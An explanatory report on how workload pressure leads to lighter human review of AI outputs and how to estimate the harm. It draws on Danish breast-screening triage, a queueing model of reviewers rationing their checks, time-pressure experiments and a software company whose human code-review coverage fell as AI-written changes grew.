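# Measuring harm from reduced human review under workload pressure in AI-assisted decisions

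## How workload pressure leads to lighter review, and what counts as harm

Many organisations have an AI system give a first answer on a case and a person check it before it takes effect. Hospitals do this with scans, welfare agencies with benefit claims, and software companies with code. The number of cases often grows faster than the number of people who can check them. Workload pressure means that more cases are waiting than reviewers can examine at their usual depth in the time available. One common response is to check some cases less. It is hard to find out whether this harms anyone, because the errors that matter most go unnoticed.

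Breast screening in the Capital Region of Denmark, the area around Copenhagen, is a well-documented case of workload pressure leading to lighter review. Until November 2021, two radiologists independently read every mammogram (breast X-ray), as is standard in most organised European programmes. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* explains that the region had too few breast radiologists and a growing number of older women to screen. The region therefore introduced an AI system that scores each examination for signs of cancer. One senior radiologist reads the low-scoring examinations. Two radiologists still read the others, with the help of the AI's markings, and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third colleague. In May 2022, the programme raised the cut-off for single reading from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale,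 so one radiologist read more of the examinations alone.

In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened before AI was introduced with 58,246 screened in the eleven months after. Single reading covered about two thirds of the later group and saved 38,977 of 116,492 reads, or 33.5%. The head of the programme estimates that a read takes one to three minutes, so this saved roughly 650 to 1,950 hours of radiologists' time. The share of women in whom screening found cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

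These are good results, but they don't establish that single reading was harmless. Women in the later group had gone a median of 993 days since their last screen, against 845 days in the earlier group, so their tumours had had about five more months to grow. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, partly addresses this: among women with similar gaps of roughly 28 to 32 months, detection still rose from 0.64% to 0.96%. The harder problem is that the region gave radiologists AI markings on the high-scoring third of examinations at the same time as it took a reader away from the rest, so better detection in the high-scoring third could hide missed cancers among the others.

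### The basic terms

Full review is the usual human check for a type of case, which in Denmark meant two readers. Light review means that this check is shortened, done by fewer people, or skipped. Triage means sorting cases by estimated risk to decide their order or how much review they get. Review coverage is the share of cases that a human examined at all. Danish coverage was 100% both before and after AI was introduced, so coverage alone is a poor measure of how thorough the checking is.

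Vejborg describes older data from the same programme, in which radiologists double-read 114,421 examinations from 2014 and 2015 and found 791 cancers. A further 327 were interval cancers, meaning they were diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due.

- *Prevalence* is the share of cases that have the condition: 1,118 of 114,421, or about 1%.
- *Sensitivity* is the share of those cases that the check finds: 791 of 1,118, or 70.8%.
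- *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that the check correctly clears. With 2,107 false alarms it was 98.1%.

Some of the 327 cancers had probably grown since the screen, so no reader could have seen them. But two experienced radiologists working without time-saving rules still missed a fair number of cancers, and lighter review has to be compared with that baseline.

Triage sharply changes prevalence. Vejborg reports that a single reader found 14 cancers among 53,438 examinations that the AI had scored as low-risk, or about one in 3,800. The true rate may be higher, since the reader may have missed some.

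Each of those 14 was a wrong AI output that a human corrected. *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes one such case from the Danish study. The AI had given a 62-year-old woman's examination a score of 2 and marked nothing suspicious. The radiologist compared the examination with her previous mammogram, saw a change, and called her back. The follow-up examination showed a 25-millimetre invasive tumour. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes human review and takes effect.

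Sensitivity is measured across all cancers, including the obvious ones that both the AI and the radiologist would find, while the catch rate is measured only across the cases that the AI got wrong. Those cases may be harder than average for a human too, so a reader with excellent sensitivity could still have a poor catch rate. They may also be easier than average if the human has information that the AI lacks. For example, all 14 Danish cancers were new or had changed since the last examination, and the AI had no earlier images to compare.

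### Planned and unplanned light review

The Danish arrangement is planned light review, in which a chosen rule and cut-off determine which cases get less attention. The programme can count the cases below the cut-off or move it back.

Unplanned light review happens when a tired or hurried reviewer checks a case less closely than they should. Mary Tate and Haibo Yang, who study information management in New Zealand, describe it in office work in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*. They write that a colleague with a generative AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, that an expert then needs hours to check it, and that experts sometimes just let the report pass. Their account is based on a panel discussion and conversations with organisations, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

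Public administration has more consequential examples. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, discusses Australia's Robodebt scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The scheme matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Robodebt used simple data-matching, and the pressure came from management as much as from a backlog. But a volume target has the same effect as a backlog because it shortens the time available for each case.

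From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In such an office, the override rate, the share of automated outputs that reviewers change or reject, would be a poor guide to accuracy. The Polish case also shows why workload is hard to isolate as a cause. Even without a backlog, automation bias can weaken review, because people follow a wrong automated suggestion that they would have rejected unaided, or miss what the system failed to flag.

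Planned and unplanned light review can occur together. Suppose a rule sends low-risk scans to only one radiologist. She knows that nearly all of them are normal, her list is long, and by late afternoon she spends half as much time on each scan as she did in the morning. The record still lists a "single read", but her check is lighter than the rule's designers assumed. Planned light review can also reduce the unplanned kind, since a rule that removes a third of all reads may leave radiologists more time for difficult examinations.

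The two kinds of lighter review also affect different cases. A triage rule is meant to reduce review where the AI is seldom wrong. Fatigue reduces it for whatever arrives at a busy hour, although *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models reviewers who respond to congestion by passing less risky-looking drafts unchecked.

### From load to harm

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, uses an inequality to describe when workload exceeds review capacity. Let *V* be the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. Reviewers can properly review everything only if *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. Otherwise, either some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a lighter check. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, but he cites evidence from patent offices that fits it. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner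 has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

Naito expects this problem to be less severe in medical diagnosis by a fixed staff, because hospitals control their own caseload and hiring may keep pace. In British radiology, however, hiring has not kept pace. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, complex imaging examinations grew by an average of 5.9% a year over five years, while the workforce that interprets them grew by 3.9%. The College puts the current shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32%.

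Once review gets lighter, harm follows only if several further things happen. The AI has to be wrong, the lighter check has to miss an error that the fuller check would have caught, and the error has to hurt someone. Multiplying these together gives an estimate:

**extra harms = cases in light review × AI error rate × (catch rate under full review − catch rate under light review) × chance that an escaped error causes harm**

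The last factor is there because an error that escapes review counts as harm only if it leaves a person worse off, for example through a later diagnosis or a wrongly stopped benefit. A false debt notice may be withdrawn before the recipient pays or worries about it, and the next screening may find a missed slow-growing tumour in time for the same treatment.

The figures below are invented. They are for 70,000 cases a year in light review, where reviewers catch 50% of errors instead of the 80% they would catch under full review. Each missed error has a 10% chance of causing harm. In the first column, the AI is wrong in 2% of these cases. In the second, triage has kept the AI's error rate in this group down to 0.5%.

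| Invented example, one year | AI wrong in 2% | AI wrong in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 1,400 | 350 |
| Escaped errors under full review | 280 | 70 |
| Escaped errors under light review | 700 | 175 |
| Harms under full review | 28 | 7 |
| Harms under light review | 70 | 17.5 |
| **Extra harms from lighter review** | **42** | **10.5** |

In the first column, 70 people come to harm under the lighter check. Full review also lets errors through, so 28 of them would have been harmed anyway. Those 28 are a reason to improve the AI or question its use, and only the other 42 count against the decision to review less. An investigation that starts from the people harmed and works backwards will struggle to tell the two groups apart, because the individual cases look alike.

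An organisation can miss the problem because, as Naito points out, institutions respond to the errors they detect. The staff in the first column correct 1,120 errors a year under full review and 700 under light review. A manager who watches the correction log sees 420 fewer corrections and might well conclude that the AI has improved.

The error rate affects the result as much as the catch rates do, which is the main argument for planned light review. Simulations of breast screening suggest that lighter review can miss few cancers. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, an editorial by Chae and Michael Yao (2026), discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into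 breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which one modelled triage scheme saved 44% of the workload and missed one cancer that double reading had found. A more cautious scheme saved 37% and missed none. Both results come from simulating a rule on examinations that radiologists had read in the usual way, so neither measures how a reader behaves once the rule is in force and the second reader is gone.

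The formula also simplifies by treating all errors as equally easy to catch and equally dangerous. It leaves out the harm reviewers do when they overrule a correct AI output, for instance by calling a healthy woman back for tests, and more review can increase that harm.

### The harm that waiting does

Full review takes staff time, and under workload pressure it also lengthens the queue, where people come to harm too. A fair comparison between lighter and fuller review therefore counts both the harm from the longer waits and the errors that fuller review still misses.

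The Royal College of Radiologists' *‘Alarm bells should be ringing’* reports that 940,900 scan results in England took longer than the one-month target in 2025. Eight in ten heads of UK radiology departments said they had seen patients' conditions worsen because of staff shortages. Each month of delay in starting cancer treatment can raise the risk of death by around 10%, presumably in relative terms, so a 20% risk would become about 22%. The College campaigns for more radiologists, and the department heads were reporting what they had seen, not counting injured patients. A late scan report also doesn't always delay treatment by the same amount. Even so, these figures make it hard to treat delay as a minor harm.

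To add delay to the invented example, suppose that full review of the 70,000 cases would lengthen the queue enough to harm one person in 2,000, or 35 people a year. Lighter review then causes 42 harms through missed errors and prevents 35 through shorter waits, a net increase of 7. If the AI error rate is 0.5%, it causes 10.5 harms and prevents 35, a net reduction of 24.5. Whether lighter review causes net harm therefore depends on how much harm delay causes, which most evaluations of human review never try to estimate. Subtraction also treats all harms as equally serious, although three weeks of anxiety about a mammogram clearly differs from a missed tumour.

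Triage can also shorten waits without making anyone's review lighter. At a hospital serving low-income patients in the United States, Maggie Chung and colleagues used AI risk scores to offer the highest-risk women an immediate reading of their mammograms. According to HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026), the time to results fell by 99.1% for those who took part, and the time to biopsy fell by 87.2%. Only 94 women had an immediate reading. With a fixed number of radiologists, other patients have to wait longer, though this matters less if they are at low risk.

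How far shorter waits offset the harm from lighter review depends on what an organisation does with the time it saves. If a hospital lets radiologists work through the backlog, patients get their results sooner. If management cuts posts instead, the queue stays as long as before, and there is no shorter wait to offset the missed errors. Tate and Yang quote a senior manager who wanted to use AI tools to shrink an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. In British radiology, AI has mostly not saved time. Among departments that use it to help interpret images, nearly three quarters told the College that it had made no difference to their workload.

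## Why reviewers check less when work piles up

Reviewers with a long queue may check less for two reasons. Some ration their time and move on when a case looks safe enough. Others mean to check properly but are so rushed or tired that they accept a wrong output they would normally catch.

### A model of checking in a queue

Bartolucci and Vivo describe rationing mathematically. In their model, an AI system drafts an answer to each case and a team of people checks the drafts. After a quick look, the reviewer estimates the probability π that a draft is wrong, using clues such as an unusual request, vague citations or a missing calculation. She then decides how many hours, *r*, to spend checking it. Her decision depends on three other quantities:

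- θ is the cost of an hour of reviewer time, which comes from the delay to everyone else in the queue.
- κ is review skill, meaning how quickly checking finds errors. After *r* hours, the remaining risk is πe^(−κr). With κ = 2, half an hour of checking removes 63% of the risk.
- *K* is the loss if an error escapes.

The reviewer picks the checking time that makes the sum of two costs as small as possible:

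**θr + Kπe^(−κr)**

The first term is the cost of making others wait, and the second is the expected loss from an error that survives the check. Checking finds the easiest errors first, so each further minute achieves less. At the very start, checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ per hour. If that is less than θ, even the first minute costs more than it saves. The reviewer therefore leaves a draft unchecked if its risk is below a threshold:

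**π\* = θ/(κK)**

If the risk is above π\*, she checks until the remaining risk has fallen to π\*, and then stops.

Congestion raises θ because an hour spent on one draft delays every case behind it. Suppose that λ cases arrive per hour at random and that the team can supply *C* hours of attention per hour. Each case takes τ hours of attention on average, including any later corrections, and *q* is the average of the squared time. A standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait as λq / 2C(C − λτ). Bartolucci and Vivo define θ by how much this wait grows when cases take slightly longer, multiplied by the arrival rate and by the cost *w* of an hour's wait. Working out the derivative gives:

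**θ = wλ³q / 2C(C − λτ)²**

The term C − λτ is the team's spare capacity. Going from 50% to 75% busy halves it, and because the formula squares this term, that alone makes θ four times as high. The same effect makes θ 25 times as high at 90% busy as at 50%. Checking could therefore change little while a team gets moderately busier and then drop steeply.

θ determines how much people check, but their checking also adds to the load that determines θ. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for the value of θ that is consistent with the load it produces. Their worked example sets κ and *K* to 2 and compares two workloads, both with 0.75 cases arriving per hour. More drafts look risky in the second workload, so reviewers have more to check and more errors to correct. As a result, the team goes from 50% to 62% busy and the average wait rises from 0.75 to 1.76 hours. θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316, and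 dividing by κ*K* = 4 gives thresholds of about 0.11 and 0.33.

The table applies their formula to four drafts.

| Reviewer's estimate of the risk | Less congested (θ = 0.426) | More congested (θ = 1.316) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | unchecked, 5% risk left | unchecked, 5% risk left |
| 25% | 26 minutes, 11% left | unchecked, 25% left |
| 50% | 46 minutes, 11% left | 13 minutes, 33% left |
| 80% | 60 minutes, 11% left | 27 minutes, 33% left |

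The draft with a 25% risk goes from a 26-minute check to none, which more than doubles the chance that an error gets through. Drafts that the reviewer thinks are probably wrong also get much less time, which an organisation would miss if it only counted the drafts people opened.

In the example, θ rises because the drafts are riskier, while the number of cases stays the same. More arrivals should normally raise θ too, but Bartolucci and Vivo call this plausible rather than automatic, because reviewers who check less also free up some time. They suspect that busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, often bring riskier cases too. If so, reviewers would raise their threshold just when more drafts needed a careful look.

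The reviewer in this model passes a risky draft because she thinks delaying everyone else would be worse. She is neither biased nor complacent, though earlier researchers have often explained careless checking under load as complacency. If θ and *K* reflect the real losses, she is right, but *K* is the loss as she counts it. If the harm falls on someone she never hears from, such as a welfare recipient who doesn't appeal, she may act as though *K* were smaller. At a given θ, halving *K* doubles the threshold.

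Skipping a check may also save less time than it seems to. In the worked example, the team later spends an average of 1.5 hours correcting each escaped error. For a draft at the congested threshold, each of the first minutes of checking would prevent about one minute of later correction (2 × 1.5 × 0.33), so the team saves almost no time overall by skipping checks on drafts just below that threshold. This holds only if the same team has to deal with the escaped errors. If patients or another department bear the consequences instead, skipping the check does save the team time.

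Corrections also help explain why work piles up. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, handling a case by hand takes an hour. With AI, the reviewer spends 30 minutes on each draft, but 15% of cases contain an error that slips through and takes hours to correct later. The average time per case falls to 51 minutes. However, the average wait depends on the squares of the case times, so a few very long cases can raise it considerably. If a case arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If nine cases arrive every ten hours, the team working by hand is close to overload, and the average wait is about 5 hours by hand and 3 hours with AI. AI can therefore shorten the queue for a team close to overload but lengthen it for a team with time to spare.

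Bartolucci and Vivo do not test any of this on data. They chose the numbers to illustrate the formulas, so the thresholds of 0.11 and 0.33 are not estimates for any real workplace. They also treat errors as accidents, but in fraud detection or content moderation, people can learn which cases get little scrutiny and aim for just below the threshold.

### Experiments on time pressure

Experimenters have mostly studied whether people in a hurry follow AI advice too readily. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests only work if a sample contains enough tumour. The experts first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images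 with an AI model's estimates, about half of which were accurate. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 judgements made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 without it. Reliance on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate), rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. Among the wrongly overturned judgements, the average error rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points.

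The increase in reliance was statistically significant. The increase in the size of errors is much less certain, since it comes from only 19 judgements in each condition that varied widely. The steady 7% is weak evidence that haste does no harm, because with 280 judgements per condition the study could easily have missed a true rise from 7% to 10%. The 7% is also a share of all judgements, including the many in which the AI was right, so it can't be converted directly into a catch rate.

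AI made the experts more accurate overall. Under the countdown, their average error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points without AI and from 11.7 to 12.2 points with it, so experts in a hurry with AI did slightly better than experts with plenty of time and no AI. Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the round with AI always came second.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same experiment, so its results are not an independent confirmation. It uses a statistical model to estimate how much weight the experts gave to their own first estimate and to the AI's. The weight on their own estimate was 0.57 without the countdown and 0.50 with it, while the weight on the AI's was 0.41 without it and 0.48 with it. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, though less strongly. Experts with more years of practice relied on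 the AI less.

As the researchers acknowledge, pathologists usually feel time pressure from a pile of specimens rather than a countdown on each one. A countdown fixes the time for every case, so reviewers cannot spend less time on a safe-looking image and more on a doubtful one. The experiment therefore leaves out the choice of how to divide time between cases, which is central to Bartolucci and Vivo's model.

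Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, studied face matching, which is used in security checks. They showed 129 members of the public pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether both pictures showed the same person, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

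Participants changed their answer in 14.8% of the ten-second trials and 17.7% of the two-second trials. People who had seen the faces for only two seconds were wrong more often at first, so they disagreed more often with an accurate system and had more reason to change their answers. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they checked carelessly. The system's help raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and the gain was larger at two seconds than at ten.

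When the system was wrong, it made people less accurate at every speed. The harm did not grow significantly with time pressure (p = 0.29), but each participant saw only two wrong answers at each speed, and accuracy on those trials fell by 44% of its starting level at two seconds, compared with 31% at ten seconds. When the system was wrong, participants who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain. If haste makes people less sure of their own judgement, they may defer to the system more, which could explain any real increase in harm under time pressure.

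The faces also disappeared before the system's answer was shown, so participants could not look again. Hua and colleagues therefore measured how much people trust advice after a short look, and we can learn little from their results about how thoroughly people check advice when they can.

*Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on service work that resembles a real queue more closely. In the experiment, a high workload made participants more willing to use an algorithm's advice. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with a good one made better recommendations and those with a poor one made slightly worse ones. According to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, the roughly 400 participants were reluctant to use the advice to make fast decisions. So people under pressure may follow an algorithm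 more often without deciding much faster.

People in all these experiments relied more on the AI when they had less time. That helps when the AI is usually right, so a higher reliance score is a poor measure of harm on its own. To find out whether people miss more errors when rushed, researchers would need far more cases in which the AI is wrong.

### Errors on busy shifts and full wards

Researchers have more evidence about workload from jobs without AI. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) covers brain and spine scans at a large academic hospital in the United States from 2014 to 2020. The hospital found errors through corrected reports and by having radiologists re-read three randomly chosen scans on each shift. The researchers divided the 643 known errors by the number of scans read.

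| Scans read in a shift | Known errors per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 11–24 | 1.59 |
| 25–66 | 2.44 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

In a separate grouping, shifts of 19 scans or fewer had the lowest rate, at 1.34. The rate at 67–90 scans was 3.03, which is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher, not 226% higher as the paper states. The fall at 91 or more scans may well be chance, since few shifts were that busy.

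The true effect of workload could be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers chose the cut-offs that separated the groups most clearly, which tends to exaggerate differences. They did not account for shift length, which ranged from six to twelve hours, so part of the effect may come from long hours rather than many scans. They also did not adjust for how complex the scans were, which could hide some of the harm because very busy shifts may contain more simple scans. The hospital also found only a fraction of all errors.

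If the error rate on the lightest shifts applied to every shift, the overall rate would fall from 2.36 to 1.34 per 1,000, or by 43%. But a radiologist who now reads 75 scans in one shift would need about four shifts at 19 scans each. Without more staff, limiting shifts to 19 scans would make the queue much longer, and the study does not estimate the resulting harm.

Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (*Stress on the Ward*, 2013) looked for a point at which hospital care suddenly gets worse. They used 2004 and 2005 records for 82,280 patients in 83 German hospitals, all with one of six dangerous conditions such as a heart attack, stroke or pneumonia. They estimate that crowding has no visible effect on deaths until a department fills 92.5% of its beds, and that deaths rise quickly above that level.

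Their explanation is that hospitals can cope at first by using spare beds, paying for overtime, bringing in temporary staff or cancelling planned operations, while doctors and nurses work harder. Once these options run out, staff start to cut corners and make more mistakes because of stress. The researchers attribute 78 of 4,247 deaths to high occupancy. That is one in 55 deaths overall, but one in seven deaths among the 17% of patients who were in a department above the threshold.

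The main confounder is early discharge. When a ward is full, doctors may send the healthier patients home to make room. The remaining patients are then sicker than usual, possibly in ways the records don't show, and more of them would die even if their care were just as good. Kuntz and colleagues adjust for this statistically, so their estimate depends on how well the adjustment works. They also measured how full the beds were and how many patients died, but didn't measure how carefully staff checked their work, and a crowded ward can harm patients in other ways, such as through late treatment or too few nurses.

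Still, a threshold like this would affect how an organisation should measure workload. A department that is 85% full on average may stay below the threshold every day or spend one week in five above it. The researchers estimate that sharing capacity among nearby hospitals would have avoided 34% of the deaths from crowding, even with the same average occupancy. A review team that tracks only the monthly average of its backlog could also miss its most dangerous days.

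The neuroradiology results do not show a clear safe zone of this kind. The error rate was already higher at 20–28 scans than at 19 or fewer, although that difference could be due to chance. The formula for θ could produce a pattern with or without a safe zone, depending on how busy the team already is.

### When busier people made no more errors

Some researchers have looked for harm from workload and not found it. Kuntz and colleagues cite an earlier study of heart and chest patients at an American hospital, in which staff fatigue had a significant effect but the number of occupied beds had no detectable effect on deaths.

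In an online experiment, Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, found that people worked faster under pressure, apparently without losing accuracy. He paid 100 workers to fill grocery orders on a screen while new orders kept arriving. Workers took an average of 16.5 seconds per order just after a new one arrived, compared with 24.1 seconds when nothing had arrived for over a minute. The error rate stayed between 10.2% and 13.1% with no clear trend (p = 0.59). It also showed no relationship with recent arrivals after Kagan controlled for queue length and each worker's ability.

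This is useful evidence that working faster doesn't always reduce quality, but it may not apply to reviewing AI outputs. Kagan measured workload by how recently an order had arrived, which is different from a backlog that lasts for months. The main task took about 22 minutes, so workers had little time to get tired. They also had to redo any order with too many mistakes, so carelessness made more work for them, whereas a reviewer who approves a wrong output often never learns about it.

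Kagan also found that workers were more likely to skip ahead to an easy order after a new order arrived. The workers who preferred easy orders were less careful in general, which could make picking easy work look like a cause of mistakes in studies of real workplaces. Among medium-sized orders, 17.2% of those picked out of turn contained errors, compared with 9.0% of the others. Most of this gap disappeared when he compared each worker's orders with that same worker's other orders. When Kagan made other workers do the easy orders first, they made about 30% fewer errors than workers who chose for themselves.

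Busy shifts could mislead researchers in the same way if less careful reviewers worked more of them. In the neuroradiology study, errors hardly clustered by radiologist in the data the researchers could check, so who worked the busy shifts probably doesn't explain much of the difference. Hospitals with more varied staff would need to compare each reviewer's busy days with their own quiet days.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

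Triage can weaken checking even when there is no queue. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described the low-prevalence effect, in which people who search images for a target miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Triage is designed to make targets rare in the group that gets light review.

In the Danish screening programme, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 145 of the older, double-read examinations, compared with one in 3,800 of those that the AI had scored as low-risk. At one to three minutes per examination, a radiologist would find a cancer every two and a half to seven hours in the first group and every 64 to 190 hours in the second. She could read low-risk examinations for weeks without being reminded that some of them contain cancer. Mixing them with high-risk ones in the same list might help, because she would see cancers more often, but only if she couldn't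 tell which were which.

Part of the effect can be rational. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in examinations with cancer as in those without. If 1% of women have cancer, a shadow raises the probability to about 9%. If one woman in 3,800 has cancer, the same shadow raises it to only about 0.3%. A radiologist who looks more closely whenever the risk is above 2% would investigate the shadow in the first group and pass it in the second, although the cancer is just as visible in both. This is the threshold rule from Bartolucci and Vivo's model, with a lower starting risk instead of a higher θ.

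An organisation therefore can't measure its reviewers' catch rate on an ordinary mix of cases and assume that it will be the same after triage. The time-pressure experiments don't show what the rate would be after triage either, because their participants saw errors often enough to have good reason to stay alert. The pathology AI was inaccurate for about half of the images, and the facial recognition system was wrong in one trial out of 13.

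Planned light review can still be worthwhile if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. In the invented example from the previous section, lighter review of the low-risk group caused 10.5 extra harms a year at a catch rate of 50%. If the rarity of errors cut that rate to 30% and left full review unaffected, there would be 17.5 extra harms. If reviewers caught nothing, there would be 28, still fewer than the 42 in the group where the AI was wrong 2% of the time. Rarity would probably weaken full review too, so the number of extra harms could be smaller. This argument depends on the AI's error rate in the low-risk group being as low as the organisation thinks, and reviewers who rarely catch an error would find it hard to notice if it isn't.

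## Recording how much review each case received

An organisation can link harm to lighter review only if it knows which cases got lighter review. Ordinary records are often not detailed enough for this. A hospital's files may show that one radiologist read a scan, but not how long the reading took or how many other scans were waiting. If a missed cancer is discovered two years later, the hospital can no longer find out how closely the radiologist looked.

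### The review log

A review log needs a row for every case the AI handled, including those that no human opened. A log that adds a row only when a reviewer opens a case leaves out the cases that got the least review.

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Queue length | How many cases were waiting when the reviewer opened this one |
| AI output and score | The AI's answer and risk score, with the version of the AI system and of the triage rule |
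| Review route | No human, one reader or two, both as planned and as it happened |
| Active minutes | Time the reviewer spent working on the case, without waiting or interruptions |
| Evidence opened | Earlier images, source documents or test results that the reviewer looked at |
| Changes made | What the reviewer changed or rejected, and why |
| Reviewer | A code for each person |
| Hours into the shift | Time since the reviewer started work |

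Recording the rule's version matters because rules change. An analyst who didn't know when the Danish screening programme raised its cut-off for single reading would mix up cases read under the old and new rules.

Active minutes are the hardest entry to get right. If software counts all the time a case is on the screen, it includes time spent on phone calls, but if it counts only the time when the mouse is moving, it can miss two minutes that a radiologist spends studying an image. Any rule will be somewhat wrong, so it matters most that the same one is used for light and full review. If managers also use the minutes to rate reviewers, the reviewers have a reason to leave cases open while they do something else.

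Which evidence a reviewer opened may be a better measure of how much review a case received than the time she took. For the 14 Danish women whose cancers a radiologist found despite a low AI score, opening the previous mammogram probably helped more than another minute with the current one would have.

### Measures from the log

Four simple measures come out of such a log:

- *Review coverage* is the share of all cases that a human examined.
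- *Minutes per case* is the typical active time among the cases that a human examined. The median is usually safer than the mean, because a few very long cases can distort a mean.
- *Approvals without comment* are cases that a reviewer accepted without changing or writing anything. They mean more in software, where reviewers usually write remarks, than in radiology, where a normal scan may need none.
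- *Override rate*, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, should be calculated among the cases that a human examined. If reviewers override 4% of what they examine and coverage falls from 89% to 68%, overrides fall from 3.6% to 2.7% of all cases, although nobody has changed how they review.

An organisation should split each measure by workload, for example by comparing cases that reviewers opened when the queue was short with cases they opened when it was long. An overall average can hide a large difference, like the one between light and busy shifts in the neuroradiology study. The comparison works best between the same reviewer's busy and quiet hours.

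### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer merged into the company's code per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 code changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

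The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 changes in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of all code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
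| At least one automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The last row looks stable only because it is a share of all changes. Among the changes that a human reviewed, approvals without comment rose from about 56% to about 70%.

The percentages also don't show how much work reviewers did. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages in the table apply to the same months, the number of changes with a human comment rose on that scale from 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers as a group therefore commented on more changes, but the total number of changes grew much faster. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without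 comment roughly doubled.

Bots made about 38% of the entries in the company's review records and wrote about half of the comments. He and colleagues had to use account names and patterns of behaviour to separate bots from people. If they had counted bot reviews, coverage would have looked nearly as good as before.

Waiting times were also misleading. They fell overall in 2026 because more changes skipped human review, which a manager might have mistaken for reviewers catching up. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took more than about 66 hours from first draft to merging, and this figure fell in 2026. For changes that received a human comment, the same figure was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked at about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

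He and colleagues also looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change than after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than repairing the AI's mistakes.

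The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out a slower or less visible one. They estimate that each developer's reverts grew to 1.4 times their earlier number while all changes grew to 1.8 times, so the share of changes that were reverted fell even though the number of reverts rose. The company may also have labelled safer changes as AI-written more often. A revert rate also doesn't count faults that nobody undoes, service failures, or code that has become harder to maintain.

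Another problem with using reverts to test the effect of lighter review is that somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and people at this company were reading a smaller share of the code. The revert rate could have stayed flat either because errors remained rare or because errors became more common while people found a smaller share of them.

### What counts as a review

Reviewers of open-source software have kept up better by some measures. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted reviews in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of merged changes that had no detectable sign of AI authorship, much as in early 2024. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically eight percentage points lower. For 42 accounts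 that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to about 20% in June 2026.

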